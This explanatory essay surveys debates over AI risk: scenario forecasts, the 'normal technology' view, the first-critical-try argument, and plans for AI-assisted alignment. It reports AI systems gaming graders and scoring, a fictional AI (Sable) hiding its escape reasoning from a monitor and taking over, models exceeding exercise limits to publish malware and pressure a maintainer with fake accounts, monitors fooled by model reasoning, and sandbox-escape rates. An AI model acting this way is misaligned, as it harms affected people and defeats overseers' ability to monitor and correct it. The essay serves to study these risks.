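Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of possibilities in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one organisation or many develop the most advanced systems.

In the slowest scenario, the *plateau*, developers run out of good data and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them. Investors lose interest, and by late 2026 progress has largely levelled off. Smaller models that run on phones and laptops still spread, many adapted to local languages and communities. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough by training a model with five times as much computing power as any previous public model.

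In the ending called *A bright winter*, the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash and many start-ups fail, but people keep using the AI they have. Doctors learn to cross-check its diagnoses, and large companies defend themselves against a rise in cybercrime. By 2029 most people treat AI as an ordinary tool.

In the other ending, *Decentralised mayhem*, FrontierAI succeeds, and four months later a rival called OmniAI releases a comparable model for anyone to download. The model has built-in protections against misuse, but outsiders remove them in December 2027. Criminals then use the model to attack retailers, delivery networks and town governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of very large models, but nobody can take back the copies already online. By 2029 companies and governments have better defences and live with constant attacks.

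In the next scenario, *Big AI*, capable agents still need human supervision, and a few American companies dominate the market. One of its endings is about what would happen if those companies became too powerful even for governments to challenge. Other scenarios include competition between countries and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, none of the scenarios is business as usual, because even today's AI would change society as it spread.

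The plateau resembles the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although their forecast does not require AI to stop improving. Coding agents became routine in 2026, much as the scenario described, but progress sped up instead of levelling off. *Decentralised mayhem* remains relevant because it shows how a great deal of harm could happen within a few months without superintelligence or misaligned goals, even while the useful applications of AI spread slowly.

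### How the view has held up in 2026

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A 16-year-old solved some open problems in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Mathematics fits this account, since a computer can check a proof and a mathematician needs no patients, customers or permits. Mathematics fits less well with the essay's prediction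 that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor have been cautious about progress in software. In May, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied existing programs. They agreed, however, that there is growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

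Adoption has been fast inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges in *What will be left for us to work on?* that software engineers and AI researchers are having to adapt first. AI companies avoid most of the usual delays because they use the product they build, and no regulator has to approve the code.

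The wider economy looks more like what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to AI. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI still cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. In May, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. This is evidence against sudden mass unemployment so far, but it does not rule out a fast transition later. In *AI 2027*, for example, the physical economy changes mainly after AI has automated AI research.

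### What would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading people to give money to charity would not disprove the second prediction, because people often do that willingly.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chance and the available data set that limit, and that trained teams with simple software can get close to it. Their prediction is hard to test because they do not say how large AI's lead over humans would have to be to count as meaningful. They also expect better AI to improve human forecasters,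 which could hide AI's advantage.

Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be clearer evidence against "AI as Normal Technology." The essay names the adoption rate as a key measure to track, and reports no case of rapid adoption in such work, even where there was no regulation. If hospitals or courts began handing over important decisions to AI within a year or two, the essay's main argument would be much weaker.

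Recursive self-improvement could be the most important challenge to this view. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to it, and argued that it would not lead to superintelligence because better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. They admitted that if it happened, they were more likely to be wrong, and probably about everything at once. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. That is a large concession, because people who expect a fast transition usually expect self-improvement to cause it. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

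Slow adoption also limits AI's benefits more than its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned AI that broke into computers by itself would not have to wait either. Protection against a takeover therefore has to come from the control measures. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, where fear of a rival could push governments to adopt systems they do not fully trust.

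### What follows for safety if they are right

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers do not have to solve alignment before AI surpasses people at most tasks. Failures would be limited enough to learn from. People would stay in charge and would still be needed, because more and more jobs would consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. Mass death would remain possible, mainly through people misusing AI.

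Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to such dangers is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think training a model to refuse harmful requests is too weak a defence, because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. A persuasive email might be advertising or part of a scam, for example, so email filters and secure browsers offer better protection than a model that refuses to write it. They would guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether the attacker is a criminal, with or without AI, or a misaligned AI.

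Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They expect restrictions to buy little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Defenders also need good AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition by default, and they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

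"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and more research could settle the matter. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. The paper also argues that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly would never be given important tasks.

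However, a system hiding its goals would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, but researchers cannot yet read a model's goals that way. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that control is enough without alignment and their decision to give speculative risks lower priority.

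Since nobody knows which side is right, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The two sides disagree about measures such as encouraging freely downloadable models, which would spread power and strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments could change course on most policies, but they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

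## The argument that safety must come first because there is only one try

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice most failures of AI and fix them before worse ones follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that this will stop working once an AI system can take over, because nobody would be left to fix a failure after that point. Their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes this argument, and they mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with methods like today's.

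### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before and After. Before, AI can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals. After, it could kill everyone if it tried. Their central argument has four premises:

1. Developers can safely test alignment only on AI that could not take over.
2. Alignment must also hold in AI that could take over.
3. The two situations differ in ways that matter to whether alignment holds.
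4. If alignment fails in AI that could take over, nobody can correct the failure.

Developers will therefore have to rely on a method that nobody has fully tested under the conditions that matter, and it will have to work the first time.

Someone could accept all four premises and still think that developers have a good chance of succeeding. To show that the method will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that first attempts at something so difficult usually fail unless the engineers understand very well what they are building. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that AI researchers clearly lack the necessary tools and theories.

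Yudkowsky wrote about the "first critical try" in a 2022 list of "lethalities", his word for reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. A try is critical if the AI is capable enough for a failure to be fatal. He thought human scientists could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compared the problem to the design of neural networks. For decades, most networks processed signals with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, until researchers discovered that a simpler function, the ReLU, worked better. Alignment may have simple, reliable solutions too, but Yudkowsky expected people to make the critical try before finding them.

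More time would not be enough without the retries. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, also from the supplement, points out that scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and changed their minds only after Galileo saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even three hundred years of work on alignment would probably end in a wrong consensus if nobody could test it on much smarter AI, and that the mistake would become clear only when a superintelligence killed everyone.

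### What their illustrations support

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country and first tests him as the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can beat him up or refuse him the job. Good behavior in the town would therefore be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The example supports the third premise, because Bob's options and incentives change when his power becomes real, but it does not show that he would abuse that power.

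Engineers who build space probes have to succeed under conditions they cannot fully reproduce on Earth. They sometimes succeed on the first try because they have a strong theory of how the probe will behave. The example therefore supports the first and fourth premises, but it also shows that people can solve such problems. AI adds a further difficulty because, unlike a probe, it could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

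The third illustration is Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. Suppose aliens offered humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy the Earth if the delivery failed. Scientists who knew only Newton's theory would have failed, even though they had an enormous amount of evidence for it and only a few small anomalies against it, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. This supports the third premise by showing that success in one range of conditions does not guarantee success in another.

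However, the error in Newton's theory grows gradually with speed. The theory underestimates an object's momentum by about 0.005% at a hundredth of the speed of light, 0.5% at a tenth, 13% at half and 56% at nine tenths. Engineers who built faster and faster ships would have seen the error grow and could have corrected the theory before the delivery. The illustration therefore works best if AI makes a large leap, or if something hides the growing error, as Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned AI would.

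### Sable, an AI not far above human level

The book also tells a story, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises. A fictional company called DeepAI runs its new model, Sable, on all its chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematics problems. During the run, Sable forms the goal of escaping and learns to think about escape in terms that the AI monitoring it does not recognise. It influences its own training so that the weaker version DeepAI sells to the public inherits the goal. Copies of that version steal the model, pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency and recruit human helpers. Sable then releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give Sable vast computing power to look for cures. Eventually it becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs people, and they all die.

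For most of the story, Sable is not far above human level. It puts off becoming a superintelligence because it is not sure it could align its own successor. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that an AI could be extremely dangerous without being vastly more intelligent than people. If they are right, the critical try could come well before anyone thinks they are building a superintelligence.

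Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, objects to the technique that makes Sable dangerous. It lets the model become much smarter by using more chips at once, and as far as he knows, nothing like it exists. He calls it an extra, unjustified assumption, because it turns a story about many competing AIs that gradually improve into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *One Extinction Scenario* that the story is not a prediction, and that many other paths lead to the same outcome. This is a reasonable defence of details such as the virus, but a weaker defence of the sudden change, which their critics doubt. Their case therefore depends on whether the argument also works without a sudden change.

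### Why gradual progress does not reassure them

Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety must come first even if AI improves slowly. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they guess that AI has thresholds at which its abilities jump, but they say their argument does not depend on this. With slow improvement, people would still at some point have to move from systems that could not take over to systems that could. Researchers could learn many details about the weaker systems, but important differences would remain.

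An AI's behaviour can also change suddenly while its abilities improve gradually. Suppose its chance of succeeding at a takeover starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, and it will try only when the chance reaches 90%. It would give no sign of its intentions for seven and a half years, and then it would attempt the takeover.

Developers could try to provoke a takeover attempt early by making a weaker AI believe it had a chance to succeed, and then train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would only show how an AI behaves when it is easy enough to fool, and that a more capable one that had found or built a real weapon would understand its situation in much more detail. Researchers could instead try to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do, but they would be relying on a theory of how those states change as AI becomes more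 intelligent, and nobody could fully test that theory beforehand either.

They make a similar argument against the idea that several superintelligences could police each other. Developers could rehearse the arrangement with weaker systems, but it would still have to work the first time it was used with systems that could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment has to be perfect. They think developers who understood an AI well enough could, in principle, build it with some tolerance for error. But they deny that a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly good future, because an AI that is nice 95% of the time today could still have goals that would lead it to get rid of people once it could.

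### Christiano's distinction

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, accepts part of this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Christiano agrees that solving a scientific problem without experiments would be incredibly hard, but he expects researchers to learn a lot from weaker systems.

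The meaning of "safety first" depends on how much developers can learn from experiments on weaker AI. If they can learn nothing, they need a complete theory before they begin, and building better AI only brings the danger closer. If they can learn a lot, they can work out much of the solution along the way, although they still have to finish before AI is able to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can learn from weak AI, so they do not defend the extreme version of the second claim. They argue that the lessons are useful only if they still apply to a very different mind. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn and whether it will be enough.

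In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also thinks that no current approach, taken alone, has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He can believe that experiments are valuable and still not be especially optimistic, because there may be too little time to do enough of them.

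### Is there a sharp threshold?

Other critics think the argument assumes a sudden change that may never come. The online discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes several of them ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability). The magazine editor Clara Collier argues that the "one shot" claim depends on an unstated belief that AI after such a leap will be too different from today's for present work to be relevant. She thinks people will get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

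Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI when he reviewed the book, also thinks it assumes a threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. He expects AI to become dangerous at different things at different times and to gain control of important systems gradually, so it is unclear what would count as the moment of takeover. An AI that controlled one company might already have enough power to keep expanding, or it might be easy to stop.

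Barak also rewrites the story of Bob. In his version, a series of Bobs start as interns and are promoted to managers, then to real mayors and governors, before one of them rules the country. If the Bobs are misaligned, each has to hide his misalignment perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. Each also has to pass up exploiting a smaller position, such as control of a company, so that a later Bob can take over the world. Barak finds this very unlikely. He expects misaligned AI to cause harm that grows from one generation to the next, long before a failure could kill everyone.

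An AI that waits for a 90% chance of success looks less plausible because developers replace their models every few months. A misaligned model that cared only about its own goals might have to act on a 10% chance or never act. If it failed, people would have a warning. But if successive models shared the same goals, each could leave the attempt to a later one.

People may respond badly even to a visible warning. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers had found damage to the shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, and some of them had warned against launching in the cold. One participant in the online discussion compares alignment to these seals, which either held back the hot gas or let the rocket explode, suggesting that engineering can fail abruptly. But because of the earlier warnings, Challenger is a better example of Barak's fear that humanity will have many shots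 at making AI safe and miss them all.

Defenders of the argument reply that developers already see failures and mostly patch the symptoms. A model that stops failing tests may only have learned to hide its misalignment, as with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. Such incidents support Barak's prediction that failures will be visible, but they do not settle whether developers will fix the causes.

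### What would weaker models fail to show?

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, questions Yudkowsky's claim that the problem would remain however gradually AI improved. The claim requires that there be important problems researchers would not have seen in weaker models even if they had looked harder, and Shlegeris says it matters whether such problems exist. He also complains that defenders of the argument keep switching between what they think will happen and what would happen if progress were gradual.

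Yudkowsky and Soares can name one such problem, which is how an AI behaves when it knows that it could take over. A weaker model cannot know this, because it could not take over. Researchers can still study most of what would contribute to that behavior, such as whether models lie, hide their abilities or resist changes to their goals. They may also find models that wrongly believe they could take over. But they cannot observe in advance an AI that has all these traits and is right that it could take over.

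Some safety researchers describe the gap using two levels of ability: a lower one at which a misaligned AI can hide its goals from every available test, and a higher one at which AI can take over. Researchers can catch and study misaligned models below the lower level, but their methods have to keep working between the two levels without being reliably tested there. That range is small if the levels are close together, but if they are far apart, many generations of models could pass every test while remaining misaligned. Better ways of examining a model's internals would help by raising the lower level.

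This makes the answer to Shlegeris's question partly measurable. Models can already recognise some tests. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems were adjusting their behaviour to what they believed an evaluator was looking for. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of good goals, though models may still be unable to hide their goals from every test. Researchers know about the problem because they have caught models adjusting their behaviour in this way.

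### The premise that carries the dispute

The first two premises are hard to reject if AI will ever be able to take over, because testing such an AI is not safe and its alignment has to hold. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. If that is still true, all the evidence about alignment so far comes from Before.

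The fourth premise is true by definition if the failure is a permanent takeover. Barak objects that many failures would fall short of that, and people could correct those. But correcting them might be difficult. Christiano described in his lectures how an AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the problem came from the AI or from officials abusing their power.

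Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise, which has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that Before and After differ in some ways that might matter, which nearly everyone accepts. The strong reading is that they differ so much that a method that worked Before will probably fail After. The weak reading is enough to show that the first critical try is dangerous, but the claim in the book's title depends on the strong one. Different conditions alone do not show that something will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The examples of Bob and Newton's mechanics make the strong reading plausible but do not establish how likely it is.

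This disagreement is mostly about facts, so evidence could in principle narrow it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises of arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The two men both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about matters such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Disagreements about extinction among the podcast's guests also came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the result suggests that optimists and pessimists do not differ mainly in how much they value survival.

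### How risk builds up over ten jumps

A simple example shows why the third premise matters. Suppose AI makes ten jumps in ability, and alignment survives each with the same probability *p*. The chance that it survives all ten is *p*¹⁰. If people can correct any failure in the first seven jumps, only the last three are critical, and the chance of avoiding an uncorrectable failure is *p*³.

| Chance of surviving each jump | All ten jumps are critical | Only the last three are critical |
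|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 51% |

Lowering the chance that alignment survives each jump from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the chance of failure over ten jumps from about 10% to 40%. A run of successful jumps would not help much in telling the two figures apart. Alignment would survive five jumps in a row 95% of the time if the true figure were 0.99 and 77% of the time if it were 0.95. Even at 0.8, it would do so 33% of the time.

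The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that surviving one jump does not change the chance of surviving the next. If alignment methods either work at every level or fail at the first jump, with an 80% chance that they work, the chance of surviving all ten jumps is 80% instead of 11%. Researchers may also improve their methods after each jump, which would make later ones safer.

The probabilities could also differ between jumps. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the jump that takes AI from Before to After to be far harder than the rest. If nine jumps each had a 99% chance of going well and that one had only a 50% chance, the chance of all ten going well would be about 46%. Success on the nine easier jumps would be little evidence of success on the hard one. Barak expects no single jump to stand out, and expects failures to be visible early enough for people to learn from them.

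### Irving's estimate of 50%

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, expects the uncertainty to last until it is too late. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in an October essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that now is the time to pause AI development.

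Irving chose his figure, which he does not claim is precise, because several of the most basic disputes about AI safety are unresolved and he does not expect anyone to resolve them in time to change course. He also thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, lists them as hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving says these skills are very close to what AI companies deliberately train for, and that concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

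This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but unresolved disputes do not by themselves imply a 50% chance of disaster. Irving says the outcome depends on AI's abilities, its motivations and what people do. Suppose a disaster requires that AI is able to kill everyone, that it is motivated to do so, and that people fail to stop it. If each condition had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be 12.5%. To bring that to 50%, each condition would need a chance of about 79%. If Irving is nearly certain that AI will have the ability, the other two would still need about 71% each. His list of skills supports a high figure for ability, but it is little evidence about motivation.

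Other estimates vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things. The estimates from Yampolskiy, Hinton and Amodei come from Axios. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports Soares's estimate, and *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Shlegeris's.

| Person | Outcome | Chance |
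|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom" from AI | 99.99% |
| Nate Soares | Humanity does not have ten years left | More than 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | Within a year, misaligned AI prevents people from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | Perhaps 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
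| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | "Doom" from AI | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takes over within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Hinton says anyone who estimates such probabilities is guessing wildly, so the table is better evidence of disagreement than of the actual risk. Still, the case for caution does not depend on Irving's figure being right. Christiano's estimate is much lower, though it covers only one year. But he also wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms, at least until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

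## The alternative of making each generation safe with help from the last

Yudkowsky and Soares picture people trying to align a system far more intelligent than themselves, with a single chance to get it right. Some researchers hope to avoid this by first aligning an AI about as capable as people are, which would then help people align a slightly more capable one. Each generation would help align the next until one was superintelligent.

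The philosopher William MacAskill defended this idea in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He complained that the book skips over a period in which people could use "potentially vast quantities of AI labour" to help align the next models (quoted in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, which criticises the plan). He expects such a period because sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely to him. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) describes the steps in more detail in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. He finds an AI takeover plausible but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have no good grounds for being almost certain of one.

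### How the chain would work

Clymer starts with AI agents that can do research projects a human expert would finish in about a year. He assumes that people can still reliably check whether agents follow instructions on such projects. Once the agents pass this check, developers ask them to build a system that people can trust with two-year projects. That system then builds one that people can trust in other fields too, such as diplomacy. After many rounds, AI is far more capable and follows instructions in a much wider range of situations.

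For this to work, building the next system has to be a task that the current one can do. Creating a trustworthy two-year agent, for example, has to be a one-year research project. Weaker agents also have to judge the work of stronger ones. Many one-year agents could split up the job of checking a single two-year agent, or give it problems whose answers only they know. For instance, they could collect hard forecasting questions about past events, look up what happened, and score the stronger agent's predictions. This could work even if they could not have made good predictions themselves.

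The plan also relies on doing a lot of research quickly. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed, which would do more than 8,000 years of work in one month. Since no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself, he sees no obvious reason for alignment to get much harder as AI improves.

*AI 2027* describes one version of this chain that succeeds, from Safer-2 to Safer-4, and one that fails, in which Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself.

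### What the first AI has to get right

Clymer considers two standards for the first AI. An AI meets the higher one, which he calls the "god emperor test", if people could give it unlimited power and it would still keep democratic institutions in charge. He thinks most humans would fail. Today's training might produce an AI that passes, but his plan requires only the lower standard, which is that the AI reliably follows instructions on hard research projects much like the ones it was trained on. To take over, it would have to disobey during the kind of work on which developers had trained it to obey.

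AI is not yet capable enough for this role. In November, the best models could manage tasks that take a person a working week, and a working year is about 50 times as long. At METR's latest doubling time, AI would manage year-long tasks in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028, and even then it would fail at half of them.

The first AI could also pass its faults on to the next. The British government's AI Security Institute warns that misaligned systems doing safety research could make future models less safe, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect. It has been using simulations of work inside an AI company to test whether Claude models would sabotage such research.

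Small faults matter much less if they shrink along the chain than if they grow. Suppose the first AI departs from its instructions in 1% of its tasks. Each successor inherits some multiple *c* of the previous error rate and adds one percentage point of its own:

e(n+1) = c × e(n) + 1

If checks remove half of the inherited errors, *c* is 0.5 and the error rate never rises above 2%. If they remove none, *c* is 1 and the rate reaches 11% after ten generations. If every generation makes the inherited errors a fifth worse, *c* is 1.2 and the rate reaches about 32%.

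Clymer in effect hopes that *c* is below 1. He describes a "basin of instruction following" in which partly aligned AI produces better aligned AI. He admits that it is unclear how hard this basin would be to reach, since AI might already be scheming against its developers by the time it can do hard research. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, but one hidden goal could do more damage than thousands of careless mistakes.

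### Anthropic's experiment with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports an experiment on part of this plan. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents study how a weaker model (the teacher) can supervise a stronger one (the student). The teacher stood in for people, and the student stood in for an AI smarter than people. Both models were small, and the student was about eight times as large as the teacher.

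The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, some of them wrongly, and the student had to learn from these labels without seeing the correct answers. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on the correct answers − teacher's score)

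The result is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct answers scored 80%, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They came up with ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and their best method recovered 97% of the gap.

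Each copy began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Many copies of one model may therefore add much less than you would expect from their number, which matters for Clymer's 10,000 researchers.

The comparison with human researchers is somewhat uneven because they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. On new subjects, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in programming. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made the student worse at programming.

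Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, combines this with the student's own initial judgments, and retrains the student on the corrected labels. It improved the score by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's judgments well enough. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' ideas work on large models, though a single failed attempt does not rule it out.

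People also chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate, and most alignment research has no single number to improve. Even on this problem, the agents gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which made the teacher irrelevant. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

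The experiment is good evidence that AI can do much of the work on an alignment problem once people have defined success, but it is weaker evidence about supervising a superintelligence. Wen and colleagues could calculate the gap only because they had the correct answers, and nobody will have those for questions that only a superintelligence can answer. Their student also had no reason to deceive its teacher. Anthropic hopes that a general solution would let people train agents to judge vaguer research that has no score, and Clymer's later generations would depend on that ability.

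### What the 2026 incidents show about testing

At every step, someone has to decide whether the new AI is trustworthy enough to build the next one. Several incidents in 2026 showed how badly tests can mislead them.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), from Anthropic, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting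 evidence about whether it was real.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a separate case from July, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

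Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone. But when they let it continue its task with all 16 pieces included, it attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would harm real people.

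This weakens one of Clymer's reasons for optimism. He had given Claude tricky ethical dilemmas and found its answers remarkably similar to those of a trustworthy person, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a task. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks, although they did not test this explanation. The first AI in the chain would spend most of its time on such tasks.

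The incidents also tested whether weaker AI can supervise stronger AI. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, based on the older model Claude Opus 4.8, on the record of what Mythos 5 had done. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other monitors, which Anthropic had recently built to block such actions as they happen, caught them reliably. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

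There are also signs of improvement. Anthropic tested eight models in simulations of the incidents. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in a security exercise, and how often it tried to escape its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, during ordinary programming work.

| Model, from older to newer | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
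| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
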